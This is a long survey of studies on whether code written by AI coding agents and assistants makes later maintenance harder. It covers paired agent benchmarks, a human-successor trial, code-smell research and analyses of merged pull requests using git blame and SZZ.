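Across all the runs, the appendix lists 2,560 pairs, including tasks that only some of the models attempted. The outcome differed in 454 pairs. In 292 of these (64.3%), the model succeeded only when it started from human code, and in the other 162 it succeeded only when it started from agent code. The mean paired difference, agent code minus human code, is therefore (162 − 292)/2,560, or −5.1 percentage points. Treating the pairs as independent gives a rough 95% interval of −6.7 to −3.5 points, but the true uncertainty is larger because the same tasks and repositories recur across models.

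The gap depended heavily on the model. By the same calculation, it was 1.0 point for GPT-5, 4.6 for Claude, 4.9 for MiniMax and 8.8 for GLM. It was also larger for refactoring tasks (8.2 points on average over the four models) than for bug fixes (about 4 points).

### What predicted failure on agent code

Patel and colleagues looked for features that distinguish the pairs in which human code won from those in which agent code won. They fitted a logistic regression to the 405 of 454 pairs with complete data to estimate how each feature changes the odds that human code won. An odds ratio of 1 means no change. An odds ratio of 1.83 would raise a 60% chance (odds of 3 to 2) to 73%.

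Four metrics compared the complexity and length of the agent's version with the human version. None helped to predict the winner, as their odds ratios were all close to 1, between 0.92 and 1.03. But the intervals are wide. The interval for cyclomatic complexity, for example, runs from 0.53 to 1.61, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible.

The clearest warning sign in the agent's version was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors. In those cases, human code had 1.83 times the odds of winning (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). A language model labelled these changes, and a human check confirmed 48 of 50 labels. Human code was also more likely to win when other models usually solved the task, and when the agent wrote a larger second change on agent code than on human code. The size of the second change can't serve as an early warning, though, because it is only known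 after the follow-on task. All the features together explained only a small part of the outcomes.

In one TypeScript project, the agent gave a menu option a "disabled" property that the human version did not have, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. The existing tests did not catch this, and the agent later copied the behaviour to a new option, so all nine tests of the follow-on task failed. In a C program, the human version of a function stopped and reported failure when a call went wrong, but the agent's version printed certain errors and carried on, which made a later test fail.

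These are latent defects. The agent's version did the wrong thing from the start, but no test exposed it until the follow-on task. Better tests of behaviour could have caught the problem at delivery, which would not be true if the problem were a confusing structure that made the code hard to change.

It is unclear how much of the gap comes from such defects. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 cases in which only the human version led to success and the agent's version differed in more than style. In 225 cases the difference was still there after the second change, but the model linked it to the failing test in only 54. Without those 54 cases, human code would still have won 238 to 162. Nobody examined the wins for agent code in the same way, so this margin is only a rough estimate of the unexplained gap.

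### SWE-Maintain

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues kept the agents' mistakes in the comparison, then separated the effect of those mistakes from that of the working code. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python repositories. Each task comes from a real change, such as a bug fix or a new feature.

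The agent attempts the second and third tasks from two starting points: the code with the developers' own changes for the earlier tasks, and the code the agent left after doing those tasks itself. Every task begins in a fresh session, so the agent inherits code but no earlier conversation, which avoids a problem that affected some chained benchmarks.

Before using a sequence, the researchers replayed the developers' changes in order and checked that the tests for all tasks so far passed, except for a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the cause is something the agent did or didn't do.

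The comparison covers five coding systems, each run with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These ten combinations would give 2,000 pairs over 100 sequences with two later tasks each, but one combination is missing two sequences, which leaves 1,996.

On the new task alone, success was 5.6 points lower when agents built on their own code than on human code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). It was lower in all ten combinations, by 0.5 to 9.5 points. The average loss was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third, when the agent was building on two of its own changes.

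Both sides start the first task from identical code, so it serves as a check on chance. The difference on that task was +1.8 points, in the opposite direction to the later losses, so running each side separately doesn't explain them.

A stricter measure counts a success only if the tests of the earlier tasks pass too. The 1,996 pairs then divide as follows:

| | Success from the agent's code | Failure from the agent's code |
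|---|---|---|
| Success from the developers' code | 325 | 346 |
| Failure from the developers' code | 66 | 1,259 |

The mean paired difference is (66 − 346)/1,996, or −14.0 percentage points. The published interval, which allows for repeated tasks within a repository, is −16.1 to −11.9. An unpaired comparison with the same success rates would need about twice as many runs to reach the same standard error.

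### A mistake that spread to the next task

A sequence from python_unidiff, a library that reads files describing code changes, shows how an agent's mistake can affect later work. In the first task, Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a helper that reads such a description from a string. The developers' version wrapped the string in an object that behaves like an open file, so the library could read it as usual. The agent instead split the string into lines, which removed the line endings. Its code failed the hidden tests, which the agent never saw.

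The second task was to let the library's main constructor accept strings directly. The agent passed when it started from the developers' code, using the file-like object. When it started from its own code, it reused its earlier line-splitting logic in the constructor, so it failed for the same reason as in the first task. This pair contributes 0 − 1 = −1 to the total.

The agent's code was not difficult to read or extend. It was wrong, and the agent extended it easily in the wrong direction.

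### Inherited test failures against code that is hard to change

To find out how much of the loss came from inherited test failures, where tests of earlier work already fail in the starting code, Pan and colleagues divided the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passed all the earlier tests:

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Strict success, developers' code | Strict success, agent's code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
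|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes, and next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

The code failed an earlier test in about two-thirds of the pairs, and these pairs account for the entire strict loss. Part of that loss comes from the definition of success, which requires an agent to repair any failure it inherits without being asked. But the success rate on the new task alone was also 7.6 points lower.

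In 28% of the pairs with inherited failures, the agent had made no valid change in the previous task, so the code may simply have lacked a feature. In 26%, tests failed because of missing names or mismatched function calls, and some of these failures may reflect the developers' choice of interface rather than wrong behaviour. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. In this last group, success on the new task still fell by 4.4 points.

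When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, starting the next task from it had no clear disadvantage. The last row leaves out 10 pairs in which the agent had already solved the next task and 18 that the researchers could not check. In that row, the strict difference was +2.7 points (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that if agent code keeps earlier tests passing, it is as good a starting point as the developers' own.

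This conclusion is slightly too strong. On the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points, with an interval of −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest disadvantage for agent code is still possible. The 619 pairs also cover easier work, because an agent's code qualified only if the agent had succeeded earlier. When the starting point was the developers' code, strict success was 54.3% on these tasks, compared with 23.7% on tasks where the agent's code had failed a test. The study can't show whether agents' working solutions to harder tasks are equally easy to build on.

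In 36 of the 619 pairs, the agent succeeded only when it started from the developers' code, and in 53, only when it started from its own. None of six properties of the earlier change, including its size and complexity, clearly predicted the 36 cases, though 36 is a small number for such an analysis. The agent did better on its own code when its earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed. Nobody could use this as a warning when the code is delivered, because it requires knowing the next task.

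One of the exceptions comes from parse_crontab, a library that interprets schedules. The agent had to make it work under Python 3. The developers defined a replacement for a Python 2 function missing from Python 3 that covered the whole file, while the agent edited only the places that used the function. Both versions passed their tests. Later code from the project relied on the developers' definition, so 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version during an unrelated task.

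This looks like a real drawback of a narrow fix, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. The people who wrote the later code had the definition available. If they had worked on the agent's version, they would presumably have noticed the missing name and written their code differently.

### A third study with newer models

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) reached a conclusion similar to that of Pan and colleagues, using newer models and repeated runs. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 Python repositories. For the paired comparison, an agent retried each early request until its code passed the hidden tests. It then attempted the next request eight times starting from its own passing code and eight times starting from the developers' code.

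Across eleven models, the success rate when starting from the model's own code minus the rate when starting from human code ranged from −3.6 to +0.8 points and averaged about −1. The gap was clearly different from zero for Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which lost 3 to 4 points each. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 96.5% of the time from human code and 95.9% from its own.

Undetected mistakes had a much larger effect. When an agent's previous request had failed its tests and nobody told the agent, the next request failed 9 to 19 points more often than the same request on the developers' code. These figures count only the new request's own tests, so the inherited failure does not automatically cause another one. When the agent repaired the mistake first, the next request failed no more often than on code that had passed its tests. This is good evidence that the mistake itself caused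 the extra failures, rather than the agent's general programming style.

In all these studies the tests were hidden from the agent, but in a real project an agent can usually run them. Cuadron and Gupta repeated the comparison with the tests for earlier requests visible to check whether this matters. For the two models with clean data in both conditions, success rose by 4 to 5 points whether the model started from agent code or human code, and the gap between the two barely changed.

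### Why agents leave inherited failures alone

In SWE-Maintain, only 1.9% of the tasks that started with an inherited failure ended with every test passing. The agents had little reason to look for the failure, because their instruction was about something else and they couldn't see the tests that exposed it.

But agents often miss inherited mistakes even when the instruction covers them. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a task that another agent had attempted and wrongly submitted as complete. The new agent received the original request and the unfinished code, with no hint that anything was wrong. The researchers compared its success with that of the same agent starting from clean code.

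On tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, success fell by 20.6 to 53.5 points across five agents. The inherited work was usually close to correct, with a median of 98.4% of the hidden tests already passing. Yet in 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. In one run, the agent inspected the inherited changes, ran the project's tests and submitted the work without editing a file. When the same agent started from clean code, it passed all 11 tests it had left failing.

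Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias. The agents seem to use the existing code to decide what remains to be done, instead of checking it against the request. Code that looks finished may therefore hinder more than having no code at all, at least for these agents. The python_unidiff mistake fits the same pattern.

### Why CodeThread found a gap

Apart from CodeThread, which doesn't address the question, the studies agree that faulty starting code makes the next task harder. The studies disagree about code that passes its tests.

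| Study | Agent code passes its tests | Agent code fails a test |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | −5.1 points | excluded |
| Pan and colleagues | −1.1 points | −7.6 points |
| Cuadron and Gupta | about −1 point | −9 to −19 points |

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing the gaps in percentage points. In CodeThread, the failure rate rose from 46.8% on human code to 51.9% on agent code, a relative increase of about 11%. In BOBA, the average failure rate for the ten models with published success rates rose from 5.6% to 6.4%, a relative increase of about 15%. The relative increases are similar, although a few models account for most of the one in BOBA. Using percentage points does not explain the result from SWE-Maintain, where success rates were closer to those in CodeThread.

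Test strength is the explanation with the most direct support. CodeThread relies on the benchmarks' existing tests to confirm that the agent restored a function correctly, and the menu option and the C program show that wrong behaviour got past them. The tests in SWE-Maintain target the behaviour the agent had just been asked to add, so they may filter out more latent defects. If so, part of CodeThread's gap has the same cause as the losses in SWE-Maintain, but in CodeThread no test had yet exposed the faults. But the 54 traced failures are too few to establish that test strength is the main reason.

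The filter in CodeThread may also have made agent code look worse. It removed any version that passed one of the tests for the next issue, including those where the agent had written a better function than the human original. For SWE-bench Verified, only 186 to 233 of the 441 tasks remained after filtering, depending on the model, although Patel and colleagues describe the loss as small. They don't report how many versions were removed because they passed such a test and how many because they were broken, so the size of any bias is unknown. In SWE-Maintain, the agent had already solved the next task in only 10 of 647 pairs.

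In CodeThread, the follow-on task always concerns the functions that the agent rewrote. In SWE-Maintain, only 61% of the later tasks change a file that an earlier developer change had touched. Suppose agent code causes a loss of 5.1 points when the next task touches it and no loss otherwise. The average loss would then be 0.61 × 5.1, or 3.1 points, which is within the interval for the new task alone but outside the interval for the strict measure. BOBA also counts against overlap as the explanation, because its requests usually share files with earlier ones and the gap was still small.

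Another possibility is that newer models write code that is easier to build on, or handle inherited code better. This is conjecture too, since nobody has run the CodeThread tasks with the newer models, but the differences between models within CodeThread are large enough to make it plausible. GPT-5 lost only 1.0 point overall, about as much as the average model in BOBA, while GLM 4.7 alone accounts for nearly half of the net loss.

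The human code may have an advantage unrelated to its quality. People wrote the follow-on issues and their tests while working with the human version, so an issue may mention behaviour that exists only there. This is a particular concern for SWE-bench Pro, because OpenAI's audit found that many of its tests required details missing from the instructions. An agent could pick up such details from the human code but not from another agent's version. SWE-bench Pro supplied more than half of CodeThread's pairs and about two-thirds of its net loss, but it is unknown whether this advantage caused the loss.

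Running each side only once probably matters less. Both CodeThread and SWE-Maintain did this, so many of the 454 split results in CodeThread may be due to chance. But chance alone should not produce a lead of 292 to 162 for human code. It could explain some of the difference between the two studies' results, because their intervals for success on the new task overlap slightly.

All three studies kept only agent code that passed, so the selection of easier cases doesn't by itself explain their disagreement either. In CodeThread, human code was more likely to win on tasks that other models usually solved, so the gap was not confined to hard tasks.

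Agent code that passes good tests probably lowers the next agent's success rate only slightly, perhaps by zero to four points depending on the model. CodeThread's larger figure seems to combine this effect with those of latent defects and some features of how CodeThread was built, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### What the comparison misses

These tests mostly used small codebases. The median repository in SWE-Maintain has 1,744 lines of Python, and the median in BOBA had 424 lines of code when its first chain began. An agent can read a program of that size in full before every change. In a large system, it has to rely on names, documentation and sensible boundaries between modules to find the code it needs to change, so poor structure could matter more there.

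The number of steps is also small. CodeThread has two and SWE-Maintain has three, which is enough for a mistake to spread but perhaps too few for a poor design to make later changes much harder. The BOBA chains are longer, but even 20 requests are few compared with the changes a busy project receives in a year.

Success rates don't measure the effort behind each success. Among the 325 SWE-Maintain pairs that succeeded from both starting points, agents used a median of 3% more tokens on their own code than on human code, although one system, OpenHands, used 19% more. Such comparisons need many runs because token use varies widely even when the setup is identical. Trivedi and Schmitt, who compared clean and messy versions of the same repositories, found that among ten identical runs, the one with the most input tokens typically used 2.5 times as many as the one with the fewest.

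An agent did the follow-on work in all of these experiments. In SWE-Maintain, it was always the same system that had written the earlier code, which may have made that code easier for it to follow. People need more time to read code and have to decide how far to trust it, so experiments in which people do the follow-on work could find difficulties that these tests cannot detect.

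## Experiments with human developers who inherit the code

If the next developer is a person instead of an agent, code that is hard to change mainly takes more time to work on. Echoes of AI, an experiment by Borg and colleagues, measured this time. Volunteers, nearly all of them professionals, added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Other volunteers then extended the resulting code without AI.

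### How the trial worked

The researchers registered their plan in advance, including the four outcomes they would measure, so they could not pick the most favourable one afterwards. The application, RecipeFinder, is a recipe website with about 2,000 lines of deliberately mediocre code. In the first task, developers had to let users filter recipes by total preparation and cooking time, and fix a bug the researchers had planted. In the second task, a new developer had to add a filter for the cost per serving. Both filters involve the same search function, so the second developer had to work directly with the first developer's code.

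Of the 449 people who signed up, 151 completed a task, and 95% of these were professional developers. In the first task, participants wrote 39 solutions with AI and 37 without it. The AI users chose their own tools, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, in the versions available between October 2024 and January 2025.

In the second task, the researchers randomly assigned developers to inherit either AI-assisted code (40 of those who finished) or unassisted code (35). In the first task, they instead assigned AI use to people who already liked working with it, because people who have to work against their habits may ignore the instructions. The AI group had more Java beginners, so a plain comparison of the groups would mix the assistant's effect with differences between the people. The researchers therefore also fitted a model that adjusts for Java skill.

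Only a third of the people assigned to the second task submitted a working solution. This could have hidden a problem, because people who inherit terrible code may give up, and the trial has no completion times for them. But the researchers invited about three successors for each solution, which implies completion rates of roughly 34% on AI-assisted code and 32% on unassisted code. These rates show no sign that AI-assisted code made more people give up.

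### What happened to the successors

None of the four outcomes differed significantly between the groups:

| Outcome of the second task | AI-assisted code | Unassisted code | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Mean CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Mean perceived productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

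Test coverage is the share of code lines that the project's tests run. Perceived productivity is the average answer to ten questions about things like focus, progress and frustration.

The median completion times differed by 37 minutes, but times varied widely within each group. A randomly chosen developer working on AI-assisted code would finish faster than one working on unassisted code only about 54% of the time (Cliff's delta of −0.079). The 95% interval for the difference in medians runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code.

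The researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about the likely size of the effect, called a prior, and updates it with the data. With a neutral prior, successors needed an estimated 12.6% less time when the first developer was a habitual AI user, with a 95% interval from 46% less to 33% more. The probability that AI assistance had saved them any time was 76% with this prior but below 40% with a pessimistic one, so the data were too weak to show whether AI assistance sped successors up or slowed them down.

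The result for CodeHealth was clearer. The final score was 0.10 points higher when the first developer was a habitual AI user (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19), whichever prior the researchers chose. Such a small gain probably doesn't save much work, since CodeHealth only weakly predicted which files AI models would break. The score rose by more (0.17 points) when an advanced Java developer wrote the first version instead of a beginner.

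The first developers' median completion time was 30.7% lower with AI, and the modelled saving for habitual users was 55.9%. The groups were not randomly assigned, but these figures agree with other experiments. The trial found no evidence that the developers who inherited the code took longer as a result.

### From "modest speedup" to no significant difference

The first version of the paper concluded that AI-assisted code "led to a modest speedup" for the next developer, though it noted that the difference was not significant. The revised version, which supersedes it, found no significant difference in completion time or code quality.

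The two conclusions come from different interpretations of the same data. Both versions give medians of 136 and 173 minutes, and the estimated saving moved only from 12.5% to 12.6%. The first version reported that an optimistic prior raised the saving to about 28%, with an interval that excluded zero. The revised version reports the result with a pessimistic prior and is much more explicit about how small the trial was.

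The trial detected no difference, but it was too small to rule out that AI-assisted code slows successors down slightly. The researchers had planned for 128 people in the second task and got 75. With that number, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations, but only a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Detecting the smaller difference reliably would take around 390 developers per group. At this trial's completion rate, researchers would have to assign more than 2,300 people to the second task alone.

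Borg and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against large effects. This is fair for slowdowns, since both analyses suggest that a slowdown of more than about a third is unlikely. It is less convincing for speedups, because the interval includes a saving of 90 minutes, which is over half the median time on unassisted code.

### Why the measurement was so noisy

Much of the recorded time had little to do with the inherited code. Developers had to set up the project on their own machines, and many had to learn an unfamiliar framework. The instructions asked for "a high level of quality" without defining it, so some people tidied for hours and others did the minimum. One developer spent an hour and a half on the second task but thought the code changes had taken less than five minutes. In a case like that, code that is twice as hard to change would add about five minutes to the total,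 which a trial of this size could not detect.

The time measurements were also unreliable. Nearly half of the participants took breaks, and for most of those who did, the researchers had to replace the recorded time with an estimate from memory, to the nearest half hour.

The successors' edits may show an early sign of trouble. On AI-assisted code, 55% of successors made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% on unassisted code. Some of them added a cost check to a condition that already checked the search term and the time limit. Agents' programs decayed in a similar way in SlopCodeBench. But successors also removed this kind of complexity more often from AI-assisted code (20% against 9%), and one follow-on task is not enough to show which tendency is stronger over time.

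### How far the result reaches

The trial tested AI assistants working alongside a developer. Some participants let the AI write most of the code, but the researchers saw no one hand the whole first task to an autonomous agent. The trial therefore can't show whether an agent's code would be harder or easier to take over. It might be harder, particularly if nobody has read it closely, or easier, since the models have improved a great deal since January 2025.

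The successors worked without AI, on one small application, and made one change within months of the original work. The experiment would not have revealed a design that becomes a burden after two years, or only in a system too large for one person to read. The researchers also excluded every first solution that failed the acceptance tests. The results are therefore most comparable to those of the paired experiments in which agents built on passing code, most of which are also consistent with a small or undetectable difference.

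Code volume may be a bigger concern than the quality of individual files. The median AI-assisted solution added 123 lines, compared with 166 for the median unassisted one. But the average was higher with AI, at 643 lines against 216, because four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each. One of them added 10,788 lines for a single filter, and about 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a styling library. Too few developers inherited solutions this large for the trial to measure how much the size hindered them, but an older experiment suggests that size matters.

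### Four companies build the same system

In 2003, the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway wanted a web system to keep track of its software engineering studies, and used the purchase as an experiment. It invited 81 consultancies to bid and received 35 offers. Four companies independently built the complete system from the same specification, as Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus describe in *Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering*. The four versions ranged from about 5,000 to about 27,000 lines of Java.

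Anda and colleagues first assessed maintainability without anyone changing the code. System D scored best and system C worst on measures of class size and the connections between classes. But C was the smallest system, which could make it easier to maintain, and the researchers knew of no validated way to combine these measures into one overall assessment. Two experienced developers hired to inspect the code rated both A and D as good and preferred A.

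After the four systems had been running side by side for two years, the underlying platform had changed and all of them needed work. Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues hired six professional developers to do it, as reported in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*. Each developer carried out three tasks on one system and then repeated them on a second, over three to four weeks. Two tasks adapted the system to the new platform and one added customised reports. A plug-in in the programming environment recorded how many seconds each developer spent on each file.

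The researchers then tested whether 12 kinds of code smell predicted the time developers spent on each file. After they adjusted for file size and the number of changes to the file, none of the 12 predicted extra effort. One smell, a class that makes little use of what it inherits from its parent, predicted less effort. Size and the number of changes accounted for almost all the variation that the model could explain. Files with smells were on average twice as long as the others, so without the adjustment for size, the smells could easily have appeared to cause extra effort. Line count was also the best predictor in SlopCodeBench, where agents inherited the code.

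The adjustment may have gone too far, however. Sjøberg and colleagues used the number of changes as a sign of how well a developer had worked, reasoning that a poor first attempt leads to rework. But messy code can cause rework too. If a smell makes a developer revise a file six times instead of three, comparing only files with equal numbers of changes hides that extra work. A later analysis of the same developers' logs, which separated reading, editing and navigating, found that smells affected editing and navigating more than file size did, although the size of the change mattered more than smells or file size.

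Expert judgement may do better than any of these measures. Yamashita and Counsell (2012) compared ways of evaluating maintainability and found experts the most accurate, because they could consider size and complexity and adapt to the kind of maintenance ahead. Code smells were a useful supplement because they identified critical code that experts sometimes overlooked.

In the four-company study, professional teams with the same specification produced systems that differed fivefold in size, without any AI. Unless an experiment controls for such variation, an effect of AI assistance has to be fairly large to be detectable. Each developer in the four-company study worked on two systems, so the researchers could partly separate a slow developer from a difficult system. In Echoes of AI, almost everyone contributed only once, so a slow developer can't be distinguished from difficult code.

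### What the first developer remembers

An experiment that hands code to a new developer cannot measure what is lost when the original author understands the code less well. In many projects, the person who wrote a feature also makes the next change to it, and works faster because they remember how it works. If people remember less about code that an AI wrote for them, they lose some of this advantage, even if the code is just as good.

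Suppose a stranger would need 100 minutes to make a change to either of two versions of a program, one written by hand and the other by an AI assistant. The developer who wrote the first version would need 60 minutes for the same change, and the developer who used the assistant would need 80. An experiment like Echoes of AI would find no difference between the versions, even though the change would take the second developer a third longer than the first.

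Borg and colleagues call this loss of understanding cognitive debt and consider it a serious risk, but their trial did not test what the first developers could explain or remember. The experiment they cite is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), in which Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed less brain activity than those who used web search or no tools, and were worse at remembering details of what they had written.

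It is uncertain how far this applies to programming. A developer usually has to run the code, find out why it fails and make it pass the tests, and may learn how it works in the process. Someone who only approves an agent's changes skips most of that. One participant in Echoes of AI, who let Cursor do nearly all the work, reported feeling "more like a product manager than a programmer".

AI can also improve a developer's understanding. Eight participants in the first task valued their assistant for helping them learn the unfamiliar framework or find their way around the project. Two of them used it only for that and then wrote all the new code themselves. The effect on understanding probably depends on how a developer uses AI, so an experiment that records only whether someone used it could find no average effect even if some developers gained understanding and others lost it.

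## Following merged code in public repositories

Trials like Echoes of AI are small because researchers have to recruit every developer. Public repositories record what happened to many thousands of changes made by agents, but nobody kept these records for research. They don't reliably show who wrote a line of code, and they rarely show which earlier change caused a bug, so researchers have to infer both.

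### Who wrote the change

Much of this research uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to August 1, 2025. *Will It Survive?*, by Rahman and colleagues, reports that the dataset has 932,791 agent pull requests, 87% of them from OpenAI's Codex. The dataset also has 6,618 human pull requests from January to June 2025 for comparison.

AIDev identifies agents by the traces they leave. Codex starts its branch names with "codex/", Devin opens pull requests from its own account, and Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Other studies look for similar traces in individual commits.

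A trace shows that an agent took part, but not that it wrote every line. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged agent pull requests to see who made the substantive code changes. The agent made all of them in 67% of the pull requests, the agent and a person each made some in 22%, and a person made all of them in 6%. Authorship was unclear in the rest.

The opposite error, counting AI-written code as human, is harder to measure. A developer who pastes in code from an assistant leaves no trace of it. Codex is a particular problem for studies of commits because it commits under the developer's own login. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a marker of Codex's involvement on fewer than 2% of its commits.

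Counting AI-written code as human usually makes agent and human changes look more alike. Suppose that 6% of agent changes and 3% of human changes need a fix, but agents wrote a third of the changes counted as human. The measured human rate is then 4%, and the ratio of the agent rate to the human rate falls from 2 to 1.5.

### Following a line with git blame

Git stores these project histories, and its `git blame` command shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Run in reverse, the command starts from an old version and finds the last commit in which each line still exists. Rahman and colleagues ran it in reverse on every line in their study and counted a line as modified at the next commit that touched its file.

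The basic version of `git blame` can count tidying as a real change. If someone moves a function to another part of a file, it treats the old lines as gone. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) collects accuracy rates from earlier research. Line-by-line blame finds the commit that introduced a piece of code in 75% to 91% of cases, compared with 94.5% to 99.2% for a version that tracks individual words and symbols.

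Errors like these matter less if they affect agent and human code equally, but copied and generated files affect human code more. In *Will It Survive?*, 34% of the human lines were in folders for third-party libraries or automatically generated code, compared with less than 4% of the agent lines. Projects replace such files in bulk, which changes every line at once. Including them raised the share of human lines that were later modified from 30.1% to 50.3%, so the main analysis leaves them out.

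### Tracing a bug back with SZZ

To find which changes caused bugs, a researcher can start from a merged change and look for later fixes, or start from a fix and work backwards. The standard method for working backwards is SZZ, an algorithm from 2005. It has four steps:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, often by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" or "crash".
2. List the existing lines that the fix deleted or changed.
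3. Run `git blame` on the version just before the fix to see which commit last touched those lines.
4. Label that commit as bug-inducing.

In firecrawl, the maintainer stopped the crash by removing the argument that used an undefined variable. Running git blame on the removed line should lead to Devin's commit. In librealsense, the maintainer added a missing definition. This leaves no old line to trace, so SZZ would probably miss Copilot's mistake.

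Such misses are common. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for the Linux kernel, where 17.47% of fixes only add lines and another 7.20% are in a different file from the cause. In one case, a developer fixed a storage driver, but the fault came from a rewrite of a shared library four years earlier.

SZZ also flags harmless commits, because the last person to touch a line may only have renamed something. On 1,500 Linux fixes with known causes, the basic algorithm found 58% of the bug-inducing commits, and 45% of the commits it flagged were correct. On five Apache projects, it found 44% of the bug-inducing commits, and 25% of its flags were correct. Lyu and colleagues built a system that lets a language model search the history with several tools. On Linux, it found 71% of the bug-inducing commits, and 79% of its flags were correct.

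### How long merged lines last

*Will It Survive?* follows 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025. Agent lines were modified later than human lines, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93) in a Cox model stratified by repository. By the end of the study, people or agents had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human lines.

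This result gives every pull request equal weight, however many lines it adds. Rahman and colleagues explain why with an invented repository that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody changes. The modified share is 91% (10,000 of 10,990 lines) if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does.

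The real data are also very uneven, with a single pull request supplying 41.6% of Devin's lines. When every line counts equally, the hazard ratio is 0.91, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference is no longer significant. The estimate changed fairly little, but the interval became much wider because a few huge pull requests now dominate.

The average also combines agents with different ratios. Copilot had a ratio of 0.75, Codex had 0.69, and Devin had 0.96, which is close to the human level. Cursor and Claude Code had ratios well above 1, but they contributed only 75 pull requests together, too few to draw a conclusion.

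The low ratios for Copilot and Codex may partly reflect when their code was merged. The median merge date was June 18, 2025 for pull requests from the supervised assistants (mostly Copilot and Codex) and April 9 for human ones. When Rahman and colleagues compared code only within the same repository and month, the ratio for the supervised assistants rose to 0.96. That estimate is imprecise because only 128 of the 657 combinations of repository and month had both agent and human code.

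Whether code survives unchanged is an ambiguous measure of its quality. A line may stay unchanged because it works well, because nobody uses it, or because nobody has found its bug yet. Developers also change good code when they add features. Among files that agents had edited, a simple model using file size and recent changes predicted later modification better than models using the words in the code. Survival therefore seems to depend at least as much on how often developers change that part of the project as on how good the code is.

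*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* tests how much the result depends on the method. Rahman and colleagues reran the comparison in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track a line and whether a rename counts as a change. Code from the supervised assistants appeared to be modified sooner only when the analysis tracked blocks of lines by their line numbers.

Whether Devin's code appeared to change significantly sooner depended on how the researchers calculated uncertainty. One commit can rewrite thousands of lines in a repository, so those lines are not independent evidence. When the researchers treated them as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed Devin's code changing significantly sooner. Only 3 did after they accounted for the grouping of lines, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. None of the analyses within repositories found a difference.

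### A false difference from "Co-authored-by"

To learn why people changed the code, Rahman and colleagues also sorted the later commits by keywords in their messages. They treated words like "fix" and "crash" as signs of a repair, and "test", "security" and "auth" (short for authentication) as signs of preventive work.

When the search also matched parts of words, preventive work appeared to make up 29.7% of the commits that changed agent code but only 18.8% of those that changed human code. The search was counting agents' signatures as security work, because the letters "auth" also occur in "Co-authored-by", the line that agents add to their commit messages. When the search matched only whole words, the shares fell to 3.9% and 3.5%. Repairs made up a slightly larger share of the commits that changed agent code (35.6%) than of those that changed human code (32.5%).

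The same error can affect any study that sorts commits by their messages, because agents write messages in their own style and often modify their own code. In the follow-up, Rahman and colleagues checked the keyword rules against 618 labels assigned by people. Agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Three language models scored 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as the agreement between two people. Developers appeared to change Devin's code for different reasons than human code only when the commits were sorted with the keyword rules.

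### Fixes within 30 days

*Who Finishes the Job?* works forwards from a merged pull request to a later one that repairs it. To find candidates, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first looked for pull requests that AIDev labels as fixes, that were merged in the same repository within 30 days, and that edit at least one of the same files. They ignored files that change constantly, such as changelogs.

A later fix to the same file is weak evidence that the original change was faulty, since the fix may concern something else in the file. Among 4,505 agent pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix, but only 4.5% had one that repaired the change itself. Two people labelled 50 pairs of pull requests and candidate fixes to set the standard, and a language model classified the remaining 4,716. A person later checked 60 pairs that the model had classified as direct fixes and found 54 correct.

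In the shorter period used to compare agents with humans, the rate of verified fixes was 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for humans. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. The method misses slower fixes, fixes made in a different file, and fixes included in a pull request with another purpose.

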